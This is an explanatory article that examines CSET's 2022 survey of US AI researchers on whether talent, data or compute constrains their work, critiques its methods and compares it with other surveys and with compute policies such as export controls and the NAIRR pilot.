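# "The Main Resource Is the Human": CSET's survey of AI researchers on talent, data and compute

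## Why did CSET survey AI researchers, and whom did it reach?

In mid-2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States what limits their work. More of them named talent than computing power. The researchers who used the most computing power were also the most concerned about running short of it.

CSET published the results in April 2023 as "The Main Resource Is the Human", by Micah Musser (lead author), Rebecca Gelles, Ronnie Kinoshita, Catherine Aiken and Andrew Lohn. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same answers and describes the method in detail. It was written for the AAAI conference, one of the main academic meetings on AI.

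### Compute, data, algorithms and people

"Compute" usually means the computing power used to develop or run AI systems, or the chips that supply it. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first developed for video games. In CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Ben Buchanan, a former director of CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, summarized modern AI for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power the "AI triad".

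His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. Engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with about 175 billion parameters, or adjustable values, to predict the next word, and ran it on high-performance computers for days.

Musser presented the survey in May 2023 at CSET's online event *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?*, where he described people as the foundation of all three corners of this triangle of algorithms, data and compute. He argued that new algorithms come from talented researchers, data sets often depend on large workforces who label examples, and better chips depend on engineers. The survey's comparison is therefore a little lopsided, because it sets compute and data beside the people they both depend on.

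### The policies that made compute central

A widely copied chart did much to focus attention on compute. It plots well-known AI models by year against the computing power used to train them, and the line bends sharply upward in 2012, when the image recognition system AlexNet drew researchers to deep learning. According to CSET's *AI and Compute*, the compute demands of top models doubled about every two years before 2012, then every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. Musser showed his audience six nearly identical versions of this chart and accepted what it implied about the previous decade. He also said that compute is attractive as a policy tool for a more practical reason, because hardware is physical and officials can see it, count it and stop it at a border.

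By his account, as CSET recorded it, the US government had acted on only part of the advice of its National Security Commission on AI. The commission's 2021 report recommended rebuilding domestic chip manufacturing, tightening export controls, giving researchers a national AI resource and winning the global competition for talent. The first three recommendations soon led to legislation, rules or a detailed plan. On talent, he saw no real attempt at the harder measures, such as raising the cap on H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers.

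The export rules announced on 7 October 2022 restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justifies them mainly on military grounds, though it quotes one official who tied China's supercomputing to its ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Musser read the rules as aimed in large part at advanced AI. That reading fits what Buchanan has said since. In *Ben Buchanan on AI*, a late-2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, he recalled that when he joined the Biden administration in 2021, he already believed computing power was central to AI development. He said he could not prove it then, but that events had since confirmed it.

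The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was meant to supply compute to researchers and students in the United States, alongside export rules that withheld it from a rival. Congress had ordered a task force to design the shared facility, and the task force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. The plan's premise was that progress at the frontier often depends on large amounts of computing power and data, which too few organisations have. The task force requested $2.6 billion over six years.

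This plan put compute first, though how far it did so is open to some dispute. Musser pointed to a line that reserves the largest awards for large computing investments, and Gelles and colleagues wrote that proposals to spend $2.25 billion on a NAIRR rest on the belief that access to compute is of paramount importance. Both readings are somewhat harsh. The $2.25 billion was also to pay for data, software and training. The line about awards concerns the maximum that any one supplier could receive, which the task force said it limited to keep a diversity of suppliers. But the task force did build its budget by costing advanced computing first and then adding estimates for everything else.

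### Why Musser doubted the charts

Musser objected to the selection of models on the famous chart. Most versions draw on a single database of "notable" models, he wrote in a 2023 article for The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*. About 75% of the latest 25 models in the database with information about compute were language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, but far fewer than three quarters of AI researchers work on language modelling. By this argument, the steep curve shows what happened in one branch of the field, and policymakers had mistaken it for the state of the whole field.

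The survey responses give this some rough support. Respondents could choose more than one field, and 143 chose natural language processing, a broader field than language modelling. That is 27% of everyone who replied, or 35% of those who finished the questionnaire. Computer vision had 151 respondents, reinforcement learning 80, robotics 72 and other fields 160.

Tim Hwang of the Institute for Progress, who moderated the May event, replied that language models may be a minority of projects but are the most important breakthrough in years, so a government worried about its lead should back the work that needs compute. Musser answered that public science funding does not normally pick the winning line of research in advance, but spreads money widely and waits to see what proves useful. That reasoning suits a grant programme better than an export rule, and it does not answer Hwang's point that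 language models are important. The argument about notable models does establish, however, that the chart does not show what a typical researcher lacks.

Gelles and colleagues could find no earlier survey that put that question to researchers directly. Most earlier surveys had been used to gather experts' forecasts of the field's future. In one of these, by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee in 2019, a majority expected progress to rise by half or more if compute were unlimited, but there was no comparable question about data or talent. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, Gelles and Kinoshita said policymakers had dominated the conversation, and they wanted to hear from people doing the work. They had expected researchers to put compute above everything else.

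Musser guessed that the academics who use the most compute work at elite universities and have the best connections in Washington, so officials hear more about compute than the median researcher would tell them. He called this speculative, and the survey did not test it.

### How CSET found its respondents

CSET wanted to survey people based in the United States who work directly on AI, so it left out those who only use it in another field. In an early notice, CSET described the survey as a collaboration with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

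To build its main list of researchers, CSET chose 20 leading AI journals and conferences by reputation and citation record, then searched the Web of Science database for everyone who had published in them between 2016 and 2021. This produced 27,172 authors who had an email address on record and a US affiliation when their paper appeared.

Academics dominate such a list because many industry researchers publish little, so the team built a second list from LinkedIn data. It searched for people with job titles such as machine learning engineer and for technical staff at 46 AI startups. It then drew about 5,000 of these profiles at random and found email addresses for 3,894 of them.

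Both lists counted each researcher once, so a doctoral student with one conference paper and the leader of a team training a very large model each had one chance to answer, and their answers carried equal weight. This is the right design for studying what researchers in general experience, but it provides much less information about the inputs behind the field's most expensive results, because few people produce those results.

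The team first tested drafts of the survey in interviews with academic and industry researchers. In late spring 2022 it sent three pilot versions to random samples of 500 people, partly to estimate how many would reply. The pilots led to no substantive changes, so the team included their answers in the final data. It sent the main survey in June, and in July it wrote again to 50 people whose first address had been invalid.

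An opening question screened out anyone who did not "build, develop, study, or maintain" AI systems at least some of the time. The rest saw 30 to 35 closed questions, depending on their jobs and projects, and one open question. The median respondent took eight minutes.

A total of 410 people finished the survey and another 123 answered part of it, and the analysis uses both groups. Of those who finished, 274 (67%) worked in academia, 120 (29%) in industry and 14 (3%) in government. Most of the industry respondents (84) worked at companies with more than 500 employees, and only 17 worked at companies with fewer than 50. Gelles and colleagues warn that some groups, including startup employees, language modellers and heavy users of compute, are too small to support strong conclusions. One would expect compute to matter most to the last two groups.

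### A response rate of 1.7%

The AAAI paper gives no response rate, although the pilots were partly meant to estimate one. The two lists add up to 31,066 addresses. The 533 responses are 1.7% of that total, and the complete responses alone are 1.3%.

At the May event, Hwang raised the concern that, with so few replies, the people who did answer might be unusual, perhaps researchers far from the mainstream with a motive to say that the orthodoxy about compute is wrong. Musser replied that the response rate looks worse than it is because many of the addresses were old and nobody was reading them any more. He said the number of responses matters much more than the rate, and that to his knowledge this was the second-largest survey of AI researchers to date. The academics were also spread almost evenly across three tiers of university.

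Some of the addresses were surely dead, since students graduate and staff change jobs, but that explains only part of the low response rate. If half were dead, the rate among working addresses would still be only 3.4%. AI Impacts, which polls researchers who publish at top AI venues about the future of the technology, reached 15% in 2023, and its *FAQ* on methods puts another large survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, at 4%. For CSET to have matched the 15%, no more than about 3,550 of its 31,066 addresses could have been working.

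Size is the weakest part of the reply. (The ranking has also aged: AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 738 respondents for that group's 2022 survey and 2,778 for 2023.) A large count reduces sampling error, the luck of the draw. With 533 people picked truly at random, a reported 50% would be accurate to within about four percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Non-response bias is a different problem, and it arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not. The share of the whole list that holds some view is

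share on the list = *r* × (share among those who answered) + (1 − *r*) × (share among those who did not),

where *r* is the response rate. With *r* at 0.017, the silent 98.3% settle the matter almost alone. Suppose half of the respondents hold a view and only 30% of the others do. The true figure is then 30.3%, and the survey is off by nearly 20 points. Ten times as many invitations, answered in the same pattern, would bring in ten times as many responses and the same error.

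A milder case is perhaps more realistic. If people who hold a view are 1.5 times as likely to reply as those who don't, a view held by 40% of the people contacted will appear in 50% of the replies. A distortion of that size could reverse a close result but not a lopsided one.

The direction of any nonresponse bias is hard to guess. People who feel short of computing resources may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about them, which would lead the survey to overstate the demand for compute. Staff at the companies that train the largest models may be too busy, or too bound by confidentiality, to answer, which would lead it to understate that demand.

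The AAAI paper's breakdown of universities covers the email domains of everyone the team invited, as well as those who started or finished the survey. Of 423 academic domains, 35% belonged to universities in the world's top 50, 27% to those ranked 51 to 200, 32% to lower-ranked ones and 6% to unranked ones. The invitations therefore went to a broad range of institutions, but the figures don't show which of them replied. Musser presented the breakdown as describing the people who answered, but conceded that, for privacy reasons, the survey had collected too little personal information to check thoroughly whether the sample was representative.

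CSET also gathered 47 responses by passing the survey through networks of contacts. It left them out of the main analysis, but reports in its online repository that the core results did not change when it redrew the core figures with them included. The findings therefore do not depend on excluding those people, but the check shows little more than that. The 47 make up 8% of the enlarged sample, so even if they had differed from the rest by 30 percentage points on some question, the total would have moved by only about 2.4 points. People who respond through a contact also cannot stand in for people who ignored an email. The repository includes the questionnaire and the analysis code, so another team could repeat the survey, but outsiders cannot reweight the raw answers because the university's research ethics rules keep them private.

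### Before ChatGPT and the export controls

The last invitations went out in July 2022, before the Commerce Department announced its chip rules in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. The task force had already published an interim report on the NAIRR proposal in May. Respondents described their most important and most compute-intensive projects from the previous five years, back to about mid-2017, and said how often a shortage had made them change their plans in the previous two years.

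## Did researchers say that talent limits them more than compute?

On the whole, researchers said that talent limits them more than compute, although a lack of data disrupted their plans at least as often as a lack of people. CSET asked what had made each respondent's best project succeed, what they would buy with a larger budget, and what had forced them to change their plans. Respondents gave compute much more weight when CSET asked what drives progress in AI as a whole.

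### What made the best projects succeed

In CSET's survey, Gelles and colleagues asked respondents which of their projects from the previous five years had contributed most to their field. For 67% of them, this was their most compute-intensive project. Respondents then rated how important various factors had been to the project's success. 90% called "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data".

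That gap is far too wide to be due to chance. But respondents rated each factor separately rather than ranking them, so the answers overlap. If 90% rated talent highly and 52% rated compute highly, at least 42% must have rated both highly.

The wording also favoured talent. A researcher whose project needed a modest but indispensable amount of computing had no reason to say that "large amounts" mattered, and one who used a standard public data set did not need "unique" data. But few researchers would say that their best work took no specialized knowledge. They were also partly rating themselves, and people tend to credit their own skill when things go well. CSET asked about projects that had gone well, so the answers could not include projects that people had dropped for lack of chips.

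### Essential inputs and binding constraints

Even a perfectly worded rating of each input's importance would not show which input limits a researcher. The limiting input, or binding constraint, is the only one that would currently raise the researcher's output if they had more of it.

Suppose that every experiment takes one researcher-month (one person working for a month) and 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Then

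number of experiments = the smaller of (researcher-months) and (GPU-hours ÷ 1,000).

Two labs with the same chips can then face opposite limits:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-months | 10 | 100 |
| GPU-hours | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Experiments it can run | 10 | 50 |
| Experiments with twice the people | 20 | 50 |
| Experiments with twice the compute | 10 | 100 |

Staff at a lab limited by talent and staff at a lab limited by compute would both call talent and compute essential, because neither lab could run an experiment without both. Their answers would differ only if someone asked what they would spend money on next, or what had held them back.

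Real labs also adapt. Lab B's staff would probably design experiments that need only 500 GPU-hours and run 100 of those, instead of sitting idle half the time. At first they would say that a lack of compute had made them revise their plans. After a few years, the smaller experiments would seem normal and the complaint might fade, even though more compute would still let them do things they now cannot.

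Gelles and Kinoshita gave AIhub much the same explanation for their results. They said that academics with little compute have already settled into subfields and projects that need little, so these academics worry less about compute than people expect. They added that more compute might still help the next set of researchers or make new problems solvable. Gelles and colleagues quote one respondent who said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

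A survey could also correctly find that talent limits most researchers even if adding compute would raise the field's total output more than adding people would. Suppose there are 80 labs like Lab A, limited by people, and 20 like Lab B, limited by compute. In this invented example, doubling everyone's staff would add 800 experiments, while doubling everyone's compute would add 1,000.

### What a doubled budget would buy

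The survey's budget question comes closest to showing what limits researchers most. CSET asked respondents to imagine that the budget for their current or most recent AI project had doubled, and to name their first spending priority. Fifty-two percent would hire people, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Lab A would hire and Lab B would buy compute, so on this evidence more than twice as many researchers are in Lab A's position as in Lab B's.

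The 52% combines two answer options, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers", which Gelles and colleagues display together as "Talent". Combining them makes the lead over compute look larger, but the more popular of the two must have drawn at least 26%, which is still more than the fifth who chose compute. If the split was close to even, though, neither option was far ahead of compute. The two kinds of hiring also meet different needs, since a team that wants another engineer to maintain its code may have all the scientific expertise it can use.

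A preference for hiring may also reflect a shortage of money for salaries rather than a shortage of talent. Respondents who would spend extra money on hiring presumably expect to find someone to hire, and a lab that could not find a suitable candidate at any wage it could afford would have less reason to put hiring first.

### Projects rejected, revised and abandoned

CSET then asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how often over the previous two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. Gelles and colleagues compared the answers for two factors at a time with Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether one set of ranked answers tends to be higher than another, and corrected for the number of comparisons. The p-values below give the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as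 the one observed. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as real if its p-value is under .05.

| Comparison | Rejecting a project | Revising a project | Abandoning a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and compute | Data more often (p < .001) | Data more often (p < .001) | Data more often (p < .001) |
| Researchers and compute | Researchers more often (p < .001) | No clear difference (p = .773) | Researchers more often (p < .001) |
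| Data and researchers | No clear difference (p = 1.0) | Data more often (p = .038) | No clear difference (p = .497) |

Compute therefore came last as a reason for rejecting or abandoning projects, which supports the headline. As a reason for revising them, it tied with researcher availability. Data ranked at least as high as researcher availability for all three decisions and higher for one, so these answers alone would probably have led to a headline about data.

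At the May 2023 event, whose recording CSET published, Musser told the audience that compute was the least cited reason in all three cases, by substantial margins. But for revised projects, the gap between compute and researcher availability was too small to distinguish from chance. This doesn't prove the two are equal. The Mann-Whitney test treats two sets of answers as if they came from different people, even though the same people gave both. A paired test, which compares each person's own answers, would probably have been more sensitive and might have detected a real difference, though it would be unlikely to overturn the results that were already clear.

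Compute shortages were still common. Some 76% of respondents had revised a project for lack of compute at least "sometimes", while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Gelles and colleagues take the 43% as a sign that some researchers have enough compute for the work they want to do. That reading is fair, but someone who has settled into a field that needs little compute will rarely consider a project that needs a lot, and so will rarely have to reject one.

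The two figures probably differ because a team short of compute can train a smaller model or run fewer trials, whereas a team without the right data, or without the one person who knows the method, may have nothing to run at all. But one respondent complained that papers are often rejected for limited experiments when the real problem was a lack of compute.

"Researcher availability" is a loose measure of talent. It could refer to a shortage of rare expertise, but a professor whose doctoral student has just graduated, or who has no time left in the week, could give the same answer. CSET's evidence on talent thus covers skill in one question, hiring in another and whether researchers are available in a third. People rank above compute on all three, apart from the tie on revised projects. This consistency makes the finding more convincing, but it also makes it harder to say what would relieve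 the shortage.

### The past decade and the next

CSET also asked how far respondents agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade, and would drive it over the next. These are the shares who strongly agreed:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| More support for AI projects | 33% | 42% | +9 |
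| Growing number of researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Compute fell from first place to fourth, and algorithms rose from last to first. Compute's fall is less dramatic than it looks, because a respondent who moved from "strongly agree" to plain agreement would lower the figure while still expecting compute to matter.

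Respondents could agree strongly with as many factors as they liked, so the columns add up to 202% and 214%. *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the study by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, wrongly treats the question as a choice of the single most important factor. The factor with the lowest share for the next decade was the growing number of researchers, at 35%, although Musser said at the event that it was compute. This low share fits poorly with the headline, because the number of researchers is the factor on the list that most directly concerns people. If better algorithms come from talented researchers, as Musser argued, the 53% for algorithms could count in talent's favour, but respondents would then be expecting more from good ideas than from greater numbers of researchers.

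The full CSET report, in a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote, warns that these forecasts may reflect researchers' interests more than any real trend, because researchers tend to find progress through sheer computing power less interesting than new approaches that need their own knowledge and creativity. It adds that greater compute often beats greater ingenuity, a "bitter lesson" that researchers may not have fully absorbed. The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods using more computation had repeatedly overtaken methods built on human insight.

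The same bias could have inflated the share of respondents, 90%, who credited skill for their best project. But respondents still seem to have recognized compute's record, since they ranked its contribution over the past decade well ahead of everything else's. Cost also gave them a reason, apart from bias, to expect less of compute in future. Musser told the audience that he and a colleague had extended the trend in training compute in an earlier CSET study, and found that by 2026 a single model would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. If spending could not keep growing at that rate, something else would have to contribute more.

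### Other surveys of what drives progress

AI Impacts asked AI researchers related questions in the same summer for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Authors from two major machine learning conferences estimated how much less AI would have progressed if the past decade had gone differently. The median answer was 25% less progress with half as much researcher effort, 35% with half the funding, and 50% with either half the work on data sets or half the algorithmic progress. The largest loss, 60%, came from a slower fall in the cost of computing hardware.

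This appears to reverse CSET's headline, but the two sets of questions differ in several ways. AI Impacts asked about the whole field's past, while CSET's questions on budgets and plans concerned a respondent's own work. AI Impacts specified that the remaining researchers would be "of the same quality", so its question covers the number of researchers but not their skill. Its hypothetical cut to computing was also larger than its cut to researchers. Hardware costs would have fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, so by the end of the period a dollar would have bought a quarter as much computing, while the number of researchers was halved. That difference may explain some of the gap between 60% and 25%.

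Grace, Stewart and colleagues put these questions to a larger group in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents again thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and that less researcher effort and less algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. However, estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, and Grace and colleagues concluded that this counts against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. They also suspected that some people had misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have eliminated all progress.

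These results match CSET's own figures for the past decade quite closely. In both surveys, compute comes first, while algorithms and the number of researchers come last. So the two groups of researchers do not seem to disagree about AI's history. The ranking depends on whether the question is about the field or about the researchers' own projects. A researcher can consistently believe that compute drove the field forward and still want another colleague more than additional compute.

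The survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), points to the same conclusion. In it, 51.2% of the experts expected unlimited compute to at least double the rate of AI progress. That is a large effect, but unlimited compute is an extreme assumption, and anyone who expected progress only to double must have thought that something else would soon limit it. Lab B, for example, could use unlimited chips to run 100 experiments instead of 50, but it wouldn't have enough people to run more.

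Studies of working AI projects give more support to the idea that talent and data are constraints. Gelles and colleagues cite reviews and interviews about why companies' AI projects succeed or fail, in which a lack of good data and skilled practitioners comes up regularly and computing resources much less often. However, the people in those studies were mostly applying existing AI tools, and few were doing new research. The participants also often mentioned the high cost of AI, which may include compute.

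A more recent survey appears to show widespread doubt about compute. AAAI (2025), the association that runs the conference where Gelles and colleagues presented their paper, polled 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The sample resembled CSET's, with 67% in academia and 19% in corporate research, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body.

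The 76% figure is weak evidence about what limits research, because AAAI asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A researcher could doubt that and still need more chips for the next experiment, or could expect scaling to succeed and still work in a team that is short of engineers. The answer also depends on what people count as a "current approach", since a new algorithm that needed a lot of compute might not qualify.

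### How far the headline holds

The researchers who answered CSET's survey reported that talent limits them more than compute. More than twice as many would hire first as would buy compute first, and they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers than for lack of compute. Ambiguous wording is unlikely to explain both results, but the response rate was under 2%, so it is unclear how well the results describe other researchers. The evidence that talent limits them more than anything else is much weaker, because respondents cited data at least as often as talent when asked about changed plans.

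CSET's own statements vary in strength. The report's executive summary says only that respondents were not "primarily or exclusively" constrained by compute, and that talent matters more "in some ways", a qualifier Gilbert + Tobin dropped when they quoted the passage. Gelles and colleagues went a little further, concluding that talent is a greater constraint than compute "for most" researchers. The budget question gives the best support for that, but 52% is too close to half for a sample of this size to establish a majority. It would be safer to say that talent limits more researchers than compute does.

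Musser went further still in his article for The Hill. He wrote that shortages of data or talent had altered respondents' plans more often than shortages of computing power had. This is true of data in all three cases and of talent in two. He also wrote that "the biggest constraint facing many AI researchers today is access to talent". That is hard to dispute because he claimed it only of "many" researchers, but the answers on changed plans don't support ranking talent above data.

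Musser proposed education, workforce programmes and higher caps on skilled immigration, which would help if capable people are scarce. But none of CSET's three measures shows whether respondents had posts they could not fill, candidates who could not get visas, or no money for another salary. Of the 85 respondents who wrote comments on a national AI research resource, 23 mentioned talent or the workforce, and one described foreign students who do excellent doctoral work and then struggle to continue in the United States. This gives some support to his immigration proposal, but it comes from a few volunteered remarks, and the figures he cited alongside the proposal have nothing to do with visas.

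## Which researchers lack compute, and would public provision help them?

Gelles and colleagues found only partial support for the common worry that technology companies have plenty of compute and universities do not. Academics had spent much less than industry researchers on compute for their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years (p < .001), but they reported similar numbers of GPU-hours (p = .200). Academics more often said that their need for compute had outgrown their access over the previous two years (p = .004), though they were not significantly more worried that a shortage would stop them contributing to AI over the next decade.

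Musser wrote in The Hill that most academics had used levels of compute "surprisingly consistent" with those in industry. But the similarity was in GPU-hours, which can be a misleading measure of computing power.

### What GPU-hours leave out

An hour on a slow chip counts the same as an hour on a fast one. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed short stretches of training on several chips to estimate how long each would take to train Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The A100 and H100 below are successive generations of Nvidia's data-centre chip, and the RTX 3090 is a desktop card.

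| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Days for four chips to train the model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 70 | 77 | 7,392 |
| A100 | 310 | 18 | 1,728 |
| H100 | about 750 | 8 | 768 |

The H100 speed figure comes from a conversion rate that CSET used in 2024. An academic with desktop cards would report almost ten times as many GPU-hours as a company team that did the same work on H100s. H100s reached customers too late to affect the survey, but the other two chips were already on sale, and one is more than four times as fast as the other.

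GPU-hours also don't measure how many chips can work together or how long people wait for them. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in April 2024, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train. One respondent described waiting two to three days for a chip. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a government-sponsored workshop, describes similar delays on shared campus computers.

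Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that academics might be using cheaper, slower chips, but still preferred to measure compute in GPU-hours rather than money. More people could answer in GPU-hours (332) than in cost (261). Spending can also understate how much compute academics use. Some 82% of academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52% of industry researchers, and those whose university has already paid for the machine may report a cost of zero. Cloud companies also give academics discounts.

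These are good reasons to distrust the spending figures, but GPU-hours don't measure computing power well either, because they ignore the speed of the chip. In 2024 an RTX 3090 cost about $1,300 and an A100 about $19,000. If academics used slower, cheaper chips, that would explain why the survey found lower spending but similar hours.

Later work suggests that typical academic and industry projects use similar amounts of compute, and that the gap is among the largest projects. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 conference papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. They found no significant difference between academia and industry in the number of chips used or in their combined speed, although industry dominated the upper end of combined speed. The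 median paper used four GPUs and the mean was 46, so a few projects used far more than the rest. Only about one in six papers reported how many GPUs it used, so the comparison is rather uncertain.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of language researchers, found an even more lopsided distribution. Fifteen of the 229 people who answered the question had access to about 86% of all the GPUs reported, while 62% had fewer than eight, though colleagues who share a cluster may each have counted the same chips. At CSET's event in 2023, Musser had asked whether the "compute divide" separates industry from academia or a few very large companies from everyone else. The later evidence favours the second. CSET compared industry as a whole with academia, so it would largely have missed such a divide, especially as 18% of its industry respondents, against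 9% of academics, gave no figure for compute use.

CSET also asked academics what might lead them to leave for industry. According to Gilbert + Tobin's account of the full report, better computing resources were a significant factor for 35% and better pay for 70%. CSET's executive summary gives no percentages, but it also states that most academics did not cite compute as a major reason. Even so, 35% is a substantial minority, and it excludes anyone who had already left academia for better computers, since they would have answered the survey as industry researchers.

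### Why heavy users worry most

The differences between heavy and light users of compute were clearer than those between academics and industry researchers. Respondents whose most compute-intensive projects had used more GPU-hours worried more about having enough compute to contribute in future, and academics at the upper end of the range worried most. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed their plans because they lacked compute, to make compute their first spending priority, and to believe that compute drives progress in AI.

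At the 2023 event, Musser offered two explanations for why researchers use such different amounts of compute. The first is that everyone would like to do compute-intensive work, but only some have the access to do it. If so, free public compute would go largely to those who have little, and would narrow the gap. The second is that researchers self-select into fields and methods that gain more or less from extra compute. Someone whose method runs well on a single chip has little use for a hundred, so in that case free compute would go largely to heavy users and widen the gap.

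CSET leaned towards self-selection, because the people most eager for more compute were already using the most. CSET warns in its full report, as quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, that an attempt to democratize AI research by providing compute "could actually backfire". Gelles and colleagues say more cautiously that broad provision could increase any existing divide.

The pattern of worry fits self-selection, but limited access to compute could also explain it. Musser allowed that access may shape a researcher's first choice of field, and that extra compute then no longer helps with the projects they have chosen. Such a researcher would be unworried today because a shortage several years ago steered them toward work that needs little compute. Gelles and Kinoshita described this adaptation to scarcity to AIhub. If they are right, free compute might do little for established researchers who don't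 use much of it, but a good deal for students who have not yet settled on a field.

Whether public provision would widen the gap also depends on how one measures it. Suppose a public scheme gives 20,000 GPU-hours to a team that already uses 100,000, and 1,000 to a team that uses 100. The gap grows from 99,900 to 118,900 GPU-hours, but the small team has 11 times as much compute as before, while the large team has only a fifth more. The small team may well get more new research out of its share. Musser said that a wider gap might be worth accepting if compute-intensive projects turned out to be more valuable.

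### Shortages that researchers stop noticing

Researchers who have adapted to having little compute may no longer report a shortage, but the field may still suffer from it. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that university groups often give up on controlled experiments that involve pre-training, the compute-intensive first stage in which a model learns from a very large data set. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its gains to the mathematical objective used in training, but controlled experiments later showed that they had given the objective too much credit. If more groups had been able to run such experiments, they might have found this out sooner. Survey respondents would not have listed the missing experiments among projects abandoned for lack of compute, because nobody had planned them.

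The academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey were less content than CSET's results might suggest. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude from this that most would run more expensive experiments if they could, which seems a little strong, since three is the midpoint of the scale. They also recruited respondents by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack for a survey about compute budgets, which probably attracted people who were short of compute. But about 60% of the respondents were doctoral students, the sort of newcomers whom Gelles and Kinoshita thought more compute might help.

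It is harder to tell whether these researchers would do better work with more compute. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with faster hardware tended to produce more highly cited papers, but the number of chips was only modestly related to citations. They caution that reputation and other institutional resources probably explain part of the pattern. Citations are also a poor guide to the value of a careful experiment that corrects an earlier result. At one major conference, accepted papers used somewhat more compute on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

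### What respondents wanted from government

CSET asked respondents which of five kinds of government support they would find useful, and let them choose more than one. Grants received 325 votes, compute 268, data 238, technical staff 148, and guidelines, standards and frameworks 124. At least half of all respondents said public compute would be useful, though only about a fifth would have spent extra money on compute first.

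The two results are compatible, because researchers can welcome a free resource without ranking it first. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer flexible help, and that compute is more flexible than data because it can run any kind of calculation. Grants are even more flexible. They are also the only item on the list that could pay for another researcher, so their lead fits the preference for hiring that researchers showed in the budget question.

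Compute was the most common of the five kinds of support mentioned in the 85 written comments on a national AI research resource. Most of its 38 mentions were about how it could help research. One commenter wrote that academic compute was "multiple orders of magnitude smaller" than that of large technology firms. Eight commenters doubted that a compute-heavy approach was right, and five doubted that government machines would stay accessible and up to date.

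Twenty-seven people discussed guidelines and standards. Some wanted shared tools and tests, and others wanted ethical or legal rules. Twenty-five wrote about grants, and several argued that researchers know their future needs better than officials do. Most of the 17 who mentioned data said that cleaned and maintained data sets are hard to find. One of the 23 who raised talent preferred "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE" to spending on hardware that would last three to five years.

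### The NAIRR pilot

The National Science Foundation and the White House science office launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024. CSET estimated that the pilot's first set of computers had a combined capacity equal to about 5,000 H100s, while Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly bought more than 150,000. The pilot could use the computers only part of the time, and by mid-2024 it had allocated AI projects roughly as much computing as the whole set could do in ten days at full speed.

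Nearly nine tenths of the pilot's initial capacity belonged to one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024. Researchers had to propose projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine, so most of the pilot's initial capacity was not open to light users.

By spring 2025, the NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way, according to its slides. *One Year In*, an account by OpenMined, one of the pilot's partners, puts the first year's requests at nearly 100 million GPU-hours. If that total came from about 600 requests, they averaged more than 160,000 GPU-hours each. Requests for 50,000 GPU-hours or less could have made up at most 30 million of the total, so at least about 70% must have come from larger requests, which would fall in the top group of CSET's survey. However, applicants had a reason to request more than they needed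 because the compute was free.

This looks like evidence for self-selection, but researchers who had missed out on large projects because they lacked compute might also request a lot of it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how much compute the applicants had used before.

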